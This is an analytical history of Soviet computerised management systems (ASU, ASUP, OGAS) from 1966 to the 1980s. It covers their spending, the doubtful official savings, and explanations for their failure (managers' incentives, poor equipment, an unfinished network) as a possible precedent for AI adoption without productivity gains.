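# Soviet automated management systems (ASU) as a precedent for AI adoption without productivity gains

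## What the Soviet systems were, what they cost and what they were said to save

An automated management system (*avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya*, or ASU) was the Soviet term for any computer system used for management or control, from bookkeeping in one office to planning for the whole country. From 1966 the Soviet government put billions of rubles into such systems, and by the end of 1985 its statisticians had counted 8,662 of them. Those in factory offices mostly took over clerks' accounting and reporting, and managers kept running their plants much as before. The Soviet programme is a possible precedent for companies that buy artificial intelligence and see no rise in productivity, because their position looks similar.

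Much of what Western readers know about ASU comes from a few people who combed through Soviet technical journals. The longest account is the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor. It relies heavily on the work of William McHenry, who had written *MIS in Soviet industrial enterprise* (1986) with Seymour Goodman, the head of a research team at the University of Arizona. The CIA report therefore adds little independent support where it agrees with McHenry and Goodman.

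An ASUP is an ASU for managing one enterprise's supply, production scheduling, accounting and planning. An ASUTP controls a physical process, such as a furnace or a refinery. OGAS was a planned nationwide network to link the systems of enterprises, ministries and planners, but nobody completed it. The Russian word *upravlenie* means both "management" and "control", so the term ASU covered both furnace controls and payroll systems, which affects the counts later in this report.

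### The enterprise and its plan

A Soviet enterprise belonged to the state and answered to the ministry for its branch of industry. The ministry set the enterprise's plan targets for output and other measures, and managers' bonuses depended on these targets. Central bodies allotted its materials. In *The Prospects for Modernizing Soviet Industry*, Popper (1990) warned against equating such an enterprise with a Western firm, because its manager had less control and faced more uncertainty and vaguer criteria for success.

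Every year the enterprise had to turn the ministry's figures into a detailed plan of its own. The CIA reported that at one large plant, the Vladimir Ilyich Electro-Mechanical Factory in Moscow, the yearly plan ran to more than 8,000 documents and about 4 million items of data. A planning department could spend six months on such a plan. If the ministry then changed the targets, which was not rare, recalculating the whole plan by hand took another three or four months, so hardly anyone did it.

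An enterprise had to request its metals 125 days before the year began and all other materials 45 days before. Most enterprises received their orders only about a month before the year began, so they had to guess what they would be making when they requested materials.

Planners set targets mainly by raising the current year's result, a method they called planning from the achieved level. If a plant could make 1,200 radios a year but made only 1,000, a 3 percent increase would set the next year's target at 1,030, which it could easily meet. If it made all 1,200, the target would be 1,236, which it could not meet, and the managers would lose their bonuses. Managers therefore had good reason to hide capacity, and so to distort the data that any computer would later process.

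### From cybernetics to a state programme

With this much paper in circulation, it was natural to see planning as an information problem, and cybernetics offered a theory of information. Soviet writers defined it as the science of control and of receiving, transmitting and transforming information in any technical, biological or economic system. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), describes how the Soviet press denounced cybernetics from 1950 as a capitalist pseudo-science while the military quietly built computers. In 1955, after Stalin's death, three leading figures in military computing defended it in print, and by 1961 the Communist Party treated it in its programme as crucial to building communism.

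Planners had an obvious reason to find computers attractive. If plans failed because nobody could collect and process enough figures in time, faster machines would fix central planning without the centre having to give anything up. From the late 1950s the engineer Aksel Berg and others argued that computers could plan the whole national economy. Some Americans believed it too. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage".

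The programme officially began in 1963, when the Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers ordered the first experiments with computers in enterprise management and planned a state network of computer centres, for which the machines did not yet exist. The large-scale effort dates from a further resolution of 6 March 1966. Bodrova and Kalinov's *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation*, a history drawn from declassified Party archives, reports that this resolution made the ministries responsible for creating, installing and running all such systems. Gerovitch holds that each ministry then built its own system, incompatible with the others, and that the government left the structure of management unchanged.

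Conyngham, in *Technology and Decision Making* (1980), saw the programme as a technological type of reform, which succeeded the failed economic reforms of 1965 and was an alternative to them. Those reforms had tried, among other things, to let suppliers and customers deal with each other directly. On this reading, the computers were a substitute for changing how the economy worked, so it is not very surprising that they did not lead to such changes.

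In September 1967, the Council of Ministers ordered 574 systems for 1968–70: 301 for enterprises, 245 for technological processes and 28 for whole branches of industry. Bodrova and Kalinov found that 143 were running by January 1969, half of them in process control. The CIA counted 414 for 1966–70, so the ministries fell more than a quarter short of the order even with two extra years included.

In 1971 the 24th Party Congress raised its ambitions again and endorsed OGAS. D. G. Zhimerin, once a minister under Stalin, was now in charge of the effort. Holland (1972), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 2, No. 6*, reported Zhimerin's plan for about 2,400 new systems by 1975 and the admission that "work is proceeding weakly" at several hundred design and research organisations. The ministries nearly met the plan for installations, with an official total of 2,309 for 1971–75.

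### How many systems, and at what price

The table gives the CIA's figures, which come from Soviet statistics. The enterprise column is approximate because it is based on rounded percentage shares. "Other" covers ministries, regional and city bodies, and separate data-processing systems.

| Five-year plan | All new ASUs | Process control (ASUTP) | Enterprise management proper | Other | Appropriations, billion rubles |
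|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 414 | 170 | about 150 | about 90 | 1 |
| 1971–75 | 2,309 | 564 | about 830 | about 910 | 3 to 5 |
| 1976–80 | 2,374 | 1,306 | about 380 | about 690 | 6 |
| 1981–85 | 3,565 | 2,611 | about 300 | about 650 | 11 (projected) |

Soviet organisations introduced 4,683 automated management systems between 1971 and 1980. Of these, 1,870 controlled physical processes and only about 1,200 served enterprise management. The number of new enterprise systems peaked in the first half of the decade and then fell by more than half, while process control kept growing.

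The best-known figure in the CIA study, that 8.4 percent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had an ASUP at the end of 1985, needs the same care. It comes from dividing 3,672 systems by 44,000, but the 3,672 include 1,485 systems of territorial organisations and some 500 data-processing systems. Without them, about 1,650 systems remain, or a little under 4 percent. This lower figure may be too low, because some of the territorial and data-processing systems probably did work for enterprises. Coverage was thin either way, though less so among large enterprises. The CIA estimated that about a third of enterprises with more than 500 employees had an ASUP, and these accounted for a disproportionate share of output.

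Soviet spending on computing of every kind was expected to total 24.5 billion rubles between 1966 and 1985. Labour was a large part of the burden. Holland (1973), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 3, No. 1*, reported that a management system typically took 250 man-years to develop. If that held for all 2,309 systems of 1971–75, they took about 577,000 man-years, or the work of some 115,000 people for the full five years. A workforce of that size seems plausible, because in 1969 K. N. Rudnev, the minister of instrument-making, whose organisations built many of the systems, had asked for 160,000 specialists to create and run them.

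### What the systems did

In the early 1970s most specialists expected an ASU to become the management system. In an article translated in JPRS's *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology* (1987), the economist V. I. Danilov-Danilyan recalled the standard view that an ASU would grow out of the existing system of economic management and make it fundamentally more effective. Its designer would redesign management itself, including its goals. By 1986 he thought designers had in practice abandoned this idea and settled for automating existing functions.

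Enterprise-level ASUs (ASUPs) were used mostly for bookkeeping. By the CIA's figures, accounting took up 40 to 50 percent of their calculations in the 1970s and planning about 40 percent. Planning chiefly meant drawing up the yearly plan by breaking the ministry's targets down into thousands of more detailed figures. So 80 to 90 percent of the computing went into work that enterprises already did by hand and had to do for the authorities above them. Systems that searched for the best of many possible plans, which had been the cyberneticians' great hope, remained rare. One exception was at the Barnaul Radio Factory, which reportedly raised production by 7 percent with optimal planning.

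Later evidence is consistent with this but more limited. In a 1984 survey of enterprises with ASUPs in Lithuania, more than 70 percent of tasks were of a "regulation" type, which the CIA's contractor took to mean accounting. The average system had only 8.5 planning tasks. The survey covered 15 enterprises in one small republic, and it counted tasks, whereas the earlier figures count calculations, so the difference between 40–50 percent and 70 percent is not evidence of a trend. The Lithuanian researchers, whose article JPRS summarised, concluded that enterprises were automating mainly accounting and that this had the smallest economic effect of any use.

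Even the clerical savings were uneven. Some enterprises reported needing less labour, while others found the work more complicated because half-automated procedures required people to transfer data between the machine and the old forms. McHenry told the journalist Daniel Seligman of seeing "over and over again" how enterprises gave figures from the computer to clerks, who copied them by hand onto the required paperwork. *The Great Soviet Computer Screw-Up*, Seligman's mid-1980s article for Fortune, also explains that managers could not make the obvious saving because the state guaranteed employment, so a computer did not easily replace people who used abacuses.

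Gerovitch reports that Soviet paperwork grew from about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or about 3,000 a year for every citizen. A two-hundredfold rise in little more than a decade is hard to believe, and it seems at least as likely that officials changed what they counted as a document. The rest of the evidence is consistent with the milder claim that computers in this setting increased the number of reports.

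### The official savings

The Soviet government nevertheless claimed large savings. According to Seligman, official data put them at 680 million rubles for 1965–70 and 2 billion for 1971–75, with 3.8 billion expected for 1976–80. Beside the appropriations they look like this:

| Period | Appropriations, billion rubles | Claimed savings, billion rubles | Savings per ruble appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
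| 1966–70 (savings 1965–70) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1971–75 | 3 to 5 | 2 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 1976–80 | 6 | 3.8 (expected) | 0.63 |

So on the government's own figures, the systems saved less in each plan period than the state had appropriated for them. This is only limited evidence that they lost money. A system that started up in 1974 had about a year to produce savings before the period ended, and it would continue to produce them afterwards. The appropriations also covered ASUs of every type, including process control, whereas Seligman attributes the savings to management information systems. The state also may not have spent all the money it appropriated.

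The official claims are also inconsistent. In 1969 Rudnev told the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that the first systems were paying for themselves in one and a half to two years. At that rate, the systems built with the billion rubles spent in 1966–70 would have saved between 500 and 670 million rubles a year, or 2.5 to 3.3 billion over 1971–75, without counting any savings from newer systems. The official figure for savings from old and new systems together over those five years was 2 billion.

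The figures would fit if the savings were yearly amounts and the word "yearly" got lost somewhere between the Soviet statisticians and Fortune. Dividing appropriations by savings then gives payback times of about 1.5 years for the first period, 1.5 to 2.5 for the second and 1.6 for the third, very close to what Rudnev claimed. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, and Seligman's wording points to totals for each period. But if the guess is right, the official return was excellent, and the question is whether to believe the way officials calculated it.

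The reported savings came from comparing output and unit production costs before and after an enterprise installed its system. If a plant made 100,000 units at 10 rubles each in the year before the computer and 110,000 units at 9.70 in the year after, the calculation would credit the computer with 30 kopecks on each of the 110,000 units, or 33,000 rubles, plus the profit on the additional 10,000 units. But the plant may also have received new machine tools, better steel or an easier mix of products that year, and the formula would attribute the gains from those to the computer too. If unit costs had already been falling by 30 kopecks a year, the computer's true saving from lower costs would be zero.

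Isolating the computer's effect would require at least a comparison with a similar plant that had no computer over the same two years. Even that comparison would have overstated the computer's benefit, because enterprises with computers were disproportionately large and high-priority, and such plants were presumably better at getting everything else too. Managers also supplied the output and cost figures, and they had their own reasons to adjust them.

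Seligman reported that Goodman and McHenry regarded the formulas as something of a joke and the savings as largely fictitious. The CIA study is nearly as harsh, describing calculations of "economic effectiveness" as problematical at best and deliberate distortions at worst. These judgments concern the method used to calculate savings. Goodman and McHenry worked from journals and interviews with émigrés and had no plant accounts from which to calculate a better number, so the real savings remain unknown. They could have been small, negative or, in some plants, respectable.

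Goodman and McHenry showed that the authorities kept measuring the wrong things. In many sectors, the bonuses of the people who ran the computers depended on how many "tasks" their systems performed and how many "subsystems" they had put in place. A computer chief scored better by splitting an accounting system into several subsystems than by building a single comprehensive one, even if the subsystems could not exchange data and someone had to re-enter the same figures in each. The Lithuanian researchers did not mention the bonuses, but they noticed the result, which was that systems were expanding "primarily in breadth", with ever more tasks, and much less in depth.

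One Soviet author, A. M. Kizhner, applied a stricter test by asking whether the systems raised profit. Kizhner worked at an automation enterprise and published in the finance ministry's journal in 1986. According to the JPRS summary, Kizhner found the systems' actual effectiveness "very low", since most enterprises used them only to save labour in accounting. The computers were so expensive that a system would not have paid for itself even if it had eliminated every administrative job in the enterprise. To cover its cost, it had to improve sales or raise production.

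## The view that managers' incentives defeated the systems

A management computer is useful to someone who can give it accurate data and act on the results. The best-known explanation of the Soviet failure is that managers could do neither. They could lose their bonuses by reporting accurate data, and their superiors decided both what they had to produce and what materials they got. *MIS in Soviet industrial enterprise*, which McHenry and Goodman subtitled "the limits of reform from above", presents the programme as an illustration of how deeply information systems are embedded in the society around them. The CIA study says that poor equipment and service did real damage, but calls the economic surroundings "more decisive".

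If this view is right, computers should have done better where nobody gained by misreporting, and that is roughly what happened. Managers' bonuses didn't depend on misreporting furnace temperatures, and process control kept growing while the number of new enterprise systems fell. The comparison is imperfect because the cheaper minicomputers went mainly to engineers. The details of what enterprises tried to do with an ASUP are better evidence.

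### Supply

Calculating how much material a factory needs seems like an ideal job for a computer. If a washing machine takes 20 kilograms of steel and the plan calls for 10,000 machines, the factory needs 200 tonnes. Managers had some reason to want these calculations, because by the 1980s ministries were examining requests for materials more closely, and a printout made a request somewhat more credible.

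But sending the ministry the exact answer was dangerous. Shortages were constant, and a factory that had asked for exactly 200 tonnes had no reserve when a delivery failed. Directors therefore padded their requests, which was easy to do by hand. With a computer, they had to either enter a false figure for the steel in each machine, which then spread to every other calculation that used it, or alter the printout, which an inspector might easily notice. They also lost the excuse of an error in manual calculation, which an enterprise caught with false figures could sometimes use.

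If the ministry had trusted computerised requests, any enterprise with a computer could have padded its own, so the ministry kept cutting them. It cut the requests of the Barnaul Radio Factory, which had one of the most widely publicised ASUPs in the country, even when the factory supplied accurate computer reports. Suppose a ministry cuts every request by 10 percent. However accurately the honest washing-machine factory calculates its needs, if it asks for the 200 tonnes it needs, it gets 180 and misses its plan, while a factory with the same needs that asks for 222 tonnes gets its 200.

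The television plant in Lvov, which also had one of the leading ASUPs, had a different problem. Its computerised system for monitoring production was designed on the assumption that supplies could be timed to the minute, but the supply authorities planned them only to within three or four months. The system was supposed to reduce lost work time significantly, but it barely did. The plant could not simply order another part when it learned that one was missing, however quickly it learned this, so the system could fail without anyone falsifying anything.

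Some Soviet specialists had hoped that computers would discipline suppliers. One of them, S. Golobokov, proposed using computers to draw up hourly delivery schedules. In 1983, after looking at supply in metallurgy, Golobokov concluded that under existing conditions computers "will not help at all". Suppliers and the railway could both fulfil their own plans no matter how irregularly the goods arrived.

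### Production

Soviet industry had much to gain from better scheduling. A survey of enterprises attributed about 40 percent of production losses to poor synchronisation and badly organised supply. Western factories were adopting software that recalculated the production schedule whenever an order or delivery changed, and Soviet designers wanted something similar.

A Soviet enterprise could negotiate its monthly targets to some extent, but its yearly targets were rather firm. If castings arrived three weeks late, a computer might work out how best to use the machines in the meantime, but the managers' bonuses would still depend on the old targets. This conflict arose in the oil industry, where specialists calculated optimal operating plans that bore no relation to the official targets, and workers followed the official plans because those determined their bonuses.

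Some of the computer's data about the factory was also out of date, and people on the shop floor had little reason to correct it. A foreman short of metal might use less per item than the official norm required, and so make more items from the same delivery. The computer would still schedule the smaller number because it used the norm. In almost all ASUPs the foreman could not change the norm without going through the bureaucracy, and presumably would not have wanted to put the practice on record anyway.

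### Accounting

Enterprises that were about to miss a monthly target sometimes counted the following month's output toward it. Suppose a factory has to make 1,000 sewing machines in March, finishes 960 and reports 1,000. If the production office, the warehouse and the payroll office keep separate files, probably nobody will notice. In a single database, the warehouse records would be 40 machines short of the reported total, and the parts for those machines would still be listed in the storeroom. Seligman explained that a manager who overstated production in an integrated system would have to overstate sales too, and would then be responsible for revenue that didn't exist.

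Much of what managers hid was necessary to keep the plant running. They had to pay workers who stood idle because supplies had not come. Some bought materials on the black market with money they got by overstating the number of workers on the payroll. They also hoarded stock against the next shortage. A system that combined records of wages, stocks and output would have made all of this easier to find, and the CIA's contractor thought it would leave a director "naked before his critics".

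The ASUPs that enterprises actually installed posed much less of a threat to managers. They usually kept separate files for each subsystem and mostly printed lists of quantities, as the old manual systems had done, with few analytical comparisons. Devices that recorded output directly on the shop floor were rare, partly for lack of demand. One would expect this pattern if managers wanted the systems to do clerical work but not to audit the enterprise.

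This evidence is inconclusive. Small disks and memories would have produced separate files even in an honest factory, and so would the bonuses for computer staff, which rose with the number of subsystems. The CIA study says only that fear of exposure "may explain" the plain listings. Soviet managers did not publish accounts of what they were concealing, so the case rests heavily on inference from their incentives. One piece of more direct evidence is an ASUP called Sigma, whose designers apparently let each part of an enterprise control its own information. Workshops hid capacity from their director much as the director hid it from the ministry, and the designers seem to have thought that workshops would resist a system that removed this protection.

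The clerks who copied printouts onto forms by hand were a less sinister part of the problem. An enterprise kept one set of accounts for the statistical and planning authorities, another for the financial authorities and a third for running production. Specialists debated redesigning the whole arrangement to suit computers, but it survived intact, including the old forms. Enterprises computerised parts of each set, and the analysis that might have reconciled the three was mostly not done.

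### Planning

The incentive problem was worst in optimal planning. A good optimisation program shows how much a factory can really produce. Under planning from the achieved level, managers wanted to keep that information from the ministry.

In a hypothetical example, a pump factory can make 1,070 pumps a year if it follows an optimal plan, but the ministry doesn't know this and has set a target of 950. Each later target is the previous year's output plus 2 percent. The managers receive 10,000 rubles for meeting the target and 100 rubles for every pump above it.

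If they carry out the optimal plan immediately, they make 1,070 pumps and collect 22,000 rubles. The next target is 1,091, which the factory can't reach, so they never get another bonus. If they make exactly what the ministry asks for, the target rises slowly, to 969, then 988, and reaches 1,070 only in the seventh year. By then they have collected 70,000 rubles, and the factory has made about 430 fewer pumps than it would have under the optimal plan.

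The result depends on how long the managers expect to stay. Over two years the optimal plan pays them 22,000 rubles and caution pays only 20,000, so a director who was about to be promoted would have run the factory at full capacity. A larger reward for exceeding the target would also change the result. Cautious managers could still use the program privately to find out how much they are hiding, as long as they kept the output from the ministry.

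Once the ministry had issued its targets, managers had more reason to optimise, because they could look for the cheapest way to meet them. But they had many targets to meet at once, and very few models could handle more than one goal. In the oil industry, the ministry had to divide its total among enterprises, none of which could meet its share, so there was no feasible plan for a computer to find. One contribution to a 1985 Soviet discussion of ASUs distinguished two planning mechanisms, "the real and the normative", and complained that designers built everything for the normative one.

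Of 22 models that specialists created for the construction industry, only two had found practical use a decade later. Bad modelling could explain this just as well as the managers' incentives that people often blame for such results. Many construction organisations tried models and rejected them as inadequate. An attempt to reduce the metal in pipes ran into both problems. The producers' economic indicators got worse and Gosplan, the state planning committee, rejected the plan, which looks like a problem of incentives. But the customers didn't want the pipes either, because the optimal plan left out the assortment they needed.

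The incentive explanation contains two claims. The first is that managers avoided accurate systems because accuracy could hurt them. The second is that even a willing manager could do little with an accurate answer, because somebody else controlled the supplies and targets. Lvov and the oil industry's operating plans are good evidence for the second claim but have almost no bearing on the first.

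### Where optimisation worked

The Barnaul factory's reported 7 percent rise in production is hard to reconcile with the incentive view. Its ministry, like the others, cut its requests regardless of the evidence, so by the logic of the pump factory its managers should have hidden their extra capacity. Perhaps publicity around the system mattered more to them than an easily met target. The figure may also be inflated, since it came from press reports of a showpiece. The CIA study doesn't explain how the factory achieved the increase, but it argues that the more integrated systems of the 1980s were likely to bring large benefits only in enterprises with enough priority to be shielded from shocks in the wider economy. As a showpiece, Barnaul may have had some of that protection.

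The fishing industry is more informative. Its ministry used a computer to prepare trawlers' trip assignments and let captains choose among the plans. The plans they chose were 3 to 4 percent better than traditional ones but still 7 to 8 percent worse than the optimum. The captains therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement.

Slow computers can't explain the other two-thirds, because the software already included the optimal calculation. Someone involved in the work said that the ministry would be ready to use it when "the economic mechanism is improved" and both the enterprise and its superiors had an interest in better decisions. This is probably the best single case for the incentive view. But captains may have preferred a plan with some slack because the sea is unpredictable and the model left things out, in which case they would have rejected the optimum under any economic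 system.

The gain seems to have been possible because the ministry was willing to accept a plan that was better but not optimal. Captains could use the computer without committing themselves to the maximum it calculated. The CIA study found a similar pattern elsewhere. The most successful models helped directors minimise deviations from the plan, which directly helped them earn their bonuses. According to the study, the involvement of senior managers was also essential. Nikolai Fedorenko, who directed the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, claimed that optimisation models cut unit costs by 5 to 7 percent. He was one of the programme's leading advocates, so the figure should be discounted somewhat, but it is in the same range as the gains at Barnaul and on the trawlers. An enterprise could apparently gain a few percent if it found a safe way to do so.

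### Ministries, power and paper

Gerovitch extends the argument from factories to ministries. In Nautilus, he describes the ministries as separate fiefdoms that did not want to share information or decisions, and says that officials used computers to protect their power. His earlier essay, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), explains how officials put cyberneticians' plans for wider reform through endless reviews, revisions and reorganisations until the reform came to a halt.

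In one case the motive is fairly plain. In the mid-1960s, economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open the network it was building to civilian use. The military replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got nothing, and that "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The story is specific, but it comes from the memoirs of Fedorenko, whose institute was on the losing side.

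The incompatibility of the ministries' systems is weaker evidence that the ministries were guarding their power. The resolution of 1966 had made each ministry responsible for its own systems, and dozens of organisations working separately will tend to build incompatible ones whatever their motives. Gerovitch's own essay describes how the Pentagon paid research groups across the United States to develop computing systems in the early 1960s, and each group built one that was incompatible with the others. The Americans later connected theirs. The ministries' interests are a more convincing explanation for why the Soviet systems stayed apart than for why they were incompatible to begin with.

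Gerovitch also makes a stronger claim than McHenry and Goodman, who argue that computers left Soviet management much as it was. He argues that computers "amplified the virtues and deficits of the system that implemented them", and that in the Soviet Union this meant paralysis. His most striking evidence is the two-hundredfold growth in paperwork, to about 800 billion documents a year.

The Nautilus article gives no source for this growth. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* gives the same figure of 800 billion. In the same passage, it cites Gerovitch for a detail that also appears in Nautilus, that a factory manager needed 60 signatures to produce a flat iron. The two articles therefore probably rely on the same source, and the Soviet count behind the figure remains unclear.

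The growth is also very hard to attribute to computers. By the end of 1985 the Soviet Union had introduced about 4,000 ASUs for purposes other than process control. If they had produced the additional 796 billion documents, each would have had to produce almost 200 million a year, or more than six every second, day and night. Statistical offices also had computers, which would bring the figure down somewhat. But much Soviet paperwork did not involve machines at all. In 1986 only 22 percent of enterprises had mechanised the whole path from collecting data to printing the results. In Georgia, machines produced 10 percent of accounting and reporting information. If the rest of the country had been like Georgia, clerks would have filled in by hand about 180 times as many documents as the entire economy used in the early 1970s.

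A change in what officials counted as a document would explain the numbers more easily. In the yearly plan of the Vladimir Ilyich factory, the average document contained about 50 lines and 500 items of data. If statisticians counted documents in one decade and lines or items in the next, they would have found a fiftyfold to five-hundredfold increase even if the amount of paperwork had not changed. There is no evidence that they did this, but a two-hundredfold rise falls within that range.

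The figures therefore don't show that computers caused paperwork to grow, or even that it grew on anything like this scale. The 1984 Lithuanian survey gives some support to Gerovitch's broader claim that computers could make Soviet management worse. As cited in the CIA study, it found that the systems had made data processing more efficient but had in some cases reduced overall efficiency.

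## The views that blame poor equipment, an unfinished network or too little time

An enterprise system can disappoint even if no manager wants it to. The computer may keep breaking down, or it may not be connected to the offices that decide what the enterprise will make and receive. The enterprise may also need more years to learn to use the system. If any of these explanations is right, McHenry and Goodman put too much of the blame on managers' incentives.

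### Poor equipment

In the programme's early years, Soviet industry supplied transistor computers without disks. Later models copied IBM's 360 and 370 series, but they failed often. In figures the CIA found for five mainframe models that the power ministry used between 1977 and 1983, the mean time between failures averaged about 200 hours, ranging from 53 hours for one model in 1977 to 1,030 for another in 1983. Seligman reported that most of the ministry's machines ran for 130 or 140 hours between failures in 1983, and took this to mean a breakdown about once a week.

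That is right for a machine that runs day and night. If the figures count running time, a computer used for 11 hours each working day, the Soviet average in 1986, would have failed about every 12 working days. But the power ministry was presumably a favoured customer, so computers in ordinary factories may have failed more often.

Repairs were hard to get. In 1985 the radio industry ministry serviced fewer than 40 percent of the computers it produced, the instrument-making ministry fewer than 12 percent and the electronics ministry none. Some managers hired moonlighting technicians or bought stolen parts.

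Just getting a computer to work could take years. McHenry found cases of computers left in boxes in the snow for more than a year or gnawed by animals. The institute that designed computer rooms recommended an aluminium false floor from a plant in Latvia. The wait was five years, the plant delivered only raw sheets, and the customer had to provide the aluminium and assemble the floor.

Users could send data over the ordinary telephone network for only nine minutes in every hour, at a practical limit of 300 bits a second and with perhaps one error per thousand characters. The yearly plan of the Vladimir Ilyich factory contained about 4 million items of data. At five characters an item and ten bits a character, the factory would have needed 51 days to send the plan to its ministry, using its nine minutes in every hour of the day and night, and about 20,000 characters would have arrived wrong.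 A leased line between Moscow and Leningrad was better but cost 50,000 rubles a year.

These faults could encourage separate files and also produce other symptoms that the incentive view attributes to managers. Without terminals on the shop floor, a foreman could not correct an outdated norm even if he wanted to. Since enterprises could rarely get packaged software, they wrote their own, often with little testing. Aven (1985), a Soviet specialist who reviewed the programme in *Outlook for Management Automation*, concluded that for a long time the hardware did not match the tasks.

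The CIA's contractor accepted most of this but thought the economic environment mattered more. One reason was that by the mid-1980s users had stopped naming hardware and software as their main problem. A participant in a Soviet round table said there was now enough hardware and the remaining barriers were "psychological". This is weak evidence about the 1970s, when enterprises installed most of their systems, using worse machines. The contractor also said that large disks, terminals and the biggest mainframes were still in short supply.

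The equipment view has more trouble explaining why existing computers were used so little. N. Moiseyev, deputy director of the Academy of Sciences Computer Center, complained in 1986 of an acute shortage of computers, but added that the country was using those it had at less than half capacity. The head of the new state computing committee said that mainframes ran 11 hours a day but did useful calculations for only three or four of them. If a lack of machines had been the main obstacle, enterprises should have been competing for the remaining hours.

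Poor equipment caused some of this idle time, since a mainframe with too few terminals can't serve many people. But the statistical administration's mainframes went from running 13.6 hours a day to 20.3 in 1985, the last year of a five-year plan. The authorities judged computer centres by how many hours their machines ran, regardless of what they ran. If the logs were accurate, breakdowns had not caused the earlier idle time.

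The timing doesn't fit the equipment explanation well either. The number of new enterprise systems peaked in the early 1970s and then fell while the computers were improving. Bad early machines could have put managers off for good, though, and many managers were more reluctant in the 1980s than they had been 20 years earlier.

The faster spread of process control doesn't settle whether these views are right. Process control ran mostly on other machines, and a furnace controller didn't need a telephone line to a ministry. The counts also cover only installations, so a ministry could report a computer installed beside a furnace even if it saved no fuel.

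Poor equipment and poor incentives also partly overlap as causes. Moiseyev described how computer makers passed complaints on to the plants that made the components, and those plants passed them to suppliers in another ministry, so there was "no one to call to account". A dissatisfied factory could not switch to another manufacturer. Better machines would have helped, especially in the 1970s, but the Lvov television plant would still not have received its parts on time.

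### The unfinished network

The mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev and was the main promoter of OGAS, thought that computers in separate enterprises could solve only part of the problem. Glushkov (1974), in *Введение в АСУ* ("Introduction to ASU"), distinguished tasks that result from a particular way of organising management from tasks that exist however management is organised. Filling in accounting forms is an example of the first kind, because a reform could abolish the forms, whereas matching a factory's output to its supplies is "objectively necessary". By this standard, enterprises used much of their computing for accounting work that a better system might not have needed.

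Glushkov argued for computers at every level because the work of managing an economy grows faster than the number of people available to do it. If each enterprise deals with a fixed share of all the others, doubling the number of enterprises quadruples the links between them, while doubling the number of people only doubles their capacity to process information. At some point, the work must exceed what everyone in the economy can do by hand. Glushkov estimated this work at 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations a year. A person who takes ten seconds over each operation and works eight hours every day can do about a million a year, so managing the Soviet economy by hand would have required ten billion people.

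He concluded that neither reorganisation nor markets could manage a modern economy without computers, and that solving all the necessary tasks would at least double its growth rate. This required systems at different levels that exchanged information by computer.

The Lvov plant is the best example in his favour. It had precise monitoring but unreliable supplies, and a network that reached the supply authorities might have made its data useful. His institute had designed the plant's system, and his team won a Ukrainian state prize for it in 1970.

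Glushkov drafted a national network between 1962 and 1964 at the request of Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964. In recordings from January 1982, published as *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, he recalled sending the draft to the government and receiving no decision. The CIA reported that the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan both wanted to dominate the network. The Calvert Journal describes a Politburo meeting in 1970 from which Brezhnev and Kosygin, whose support Glushkov expected, were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through a counterproposal that allowed computers at important production centres but no links between them. Party congresses kept endorsing OGAS but set no date for it.

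Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, a history based on archives and interviews in Moscow and Kiev, blames the failure mainly on such conflicts. He argues that the Soviet projects failed because ministries, agencies and officials competed without anyone to regulate them, while state subsidies and cooperation between researchers produced ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet. Peters started from a draft article by Gerovitch, so their agreement about the ministries is not entirely independent.

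The networks that Soviet organisations built support Peters's argument. By the mid-1980s the civil aviation authority had a reservation network with eight main computers and 1,000 terminals, and the Moscow Savings Bank had a network with 3,000 terminals. Both relied on Soviet equipment, but each served a single organisation. A lack of money was probably not decisive at first either. In one simulation, linking a computer centre in Yerevan to about 40 cities cost 74 million rubles, less than 1 percent of the 11 billion that the state planned to spend on ASUs in 1981–85. The full scheme was far larger, with 200 regional centres, 2,500 centres for branches of industry and 22,000 others.

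The network and the enterprise systems failed for overlapping reasons. Agencies fought over who would control the network, while factory managers worried about their targets and bonuses. In both cases, information gave its holder something to bargain with. The state built about 17 shared regional computer centres in the first half of the 1980s, and early ones had around 30 subscribers each, compared with an original projection of 1,000 to 1,500. Enterprises did not want their primary data on a computer that someone else controlled. At least until 1981, they also had to pay for outside computing from their administrative budgets, which the plan required them to cut.

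Some resistance had little to do with secrecy. Glushkov obtained orders for 600 systems in nine ministries to follow a standard design from the Kuntsevo radio plant. By his account, only the Ministry of Machine Building, which had started late, really did this. The others had developed their own systems and did not want to give them up, although some put the Kuntsevo name on them.

Glushkov's calculation shows, at most, that a large economy needs a lot of computing. It doesn't show that a finished network would have worked, or that the computers must belong to one national system. American companies coordinated a larger economy without one. The calculation also doesn't account for false data. In his preface, Glushkov called economic incentives very important for effective management, but he left most questions about them out of the book. The ministry that cut the Barnaul factory's requests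 already had accurate computer reports, so a faster line would only have delivered the same reports sooner.

*The Failure of Automated System of Planning Calculations* (2022) attributes the failure of Gosplan's own computer system to contradictions in the agency's theory and methods. If that is right, a finished network would have carried better data to planners who could not make good use of it.

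### Too little time

American companies had better computers, working telephones and competitors, but for years their computers brought little measurable gain in productivity either. In July 1987, a month before the CIA published its study, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. If rich market economies needed decades to benefit from computers, the Soviet results may have reflected an ordinary delay.

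Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993) listed four possible causes of the paradox. Statisticians may have mismeasured the benefits, for example by missing better quality and more choice. The benefits may have lagged because people had to learn to use computers. Firms may have used computers to take customers from one another, which redistributed profits without changing the total. Or managers may have bought and used computers badly.

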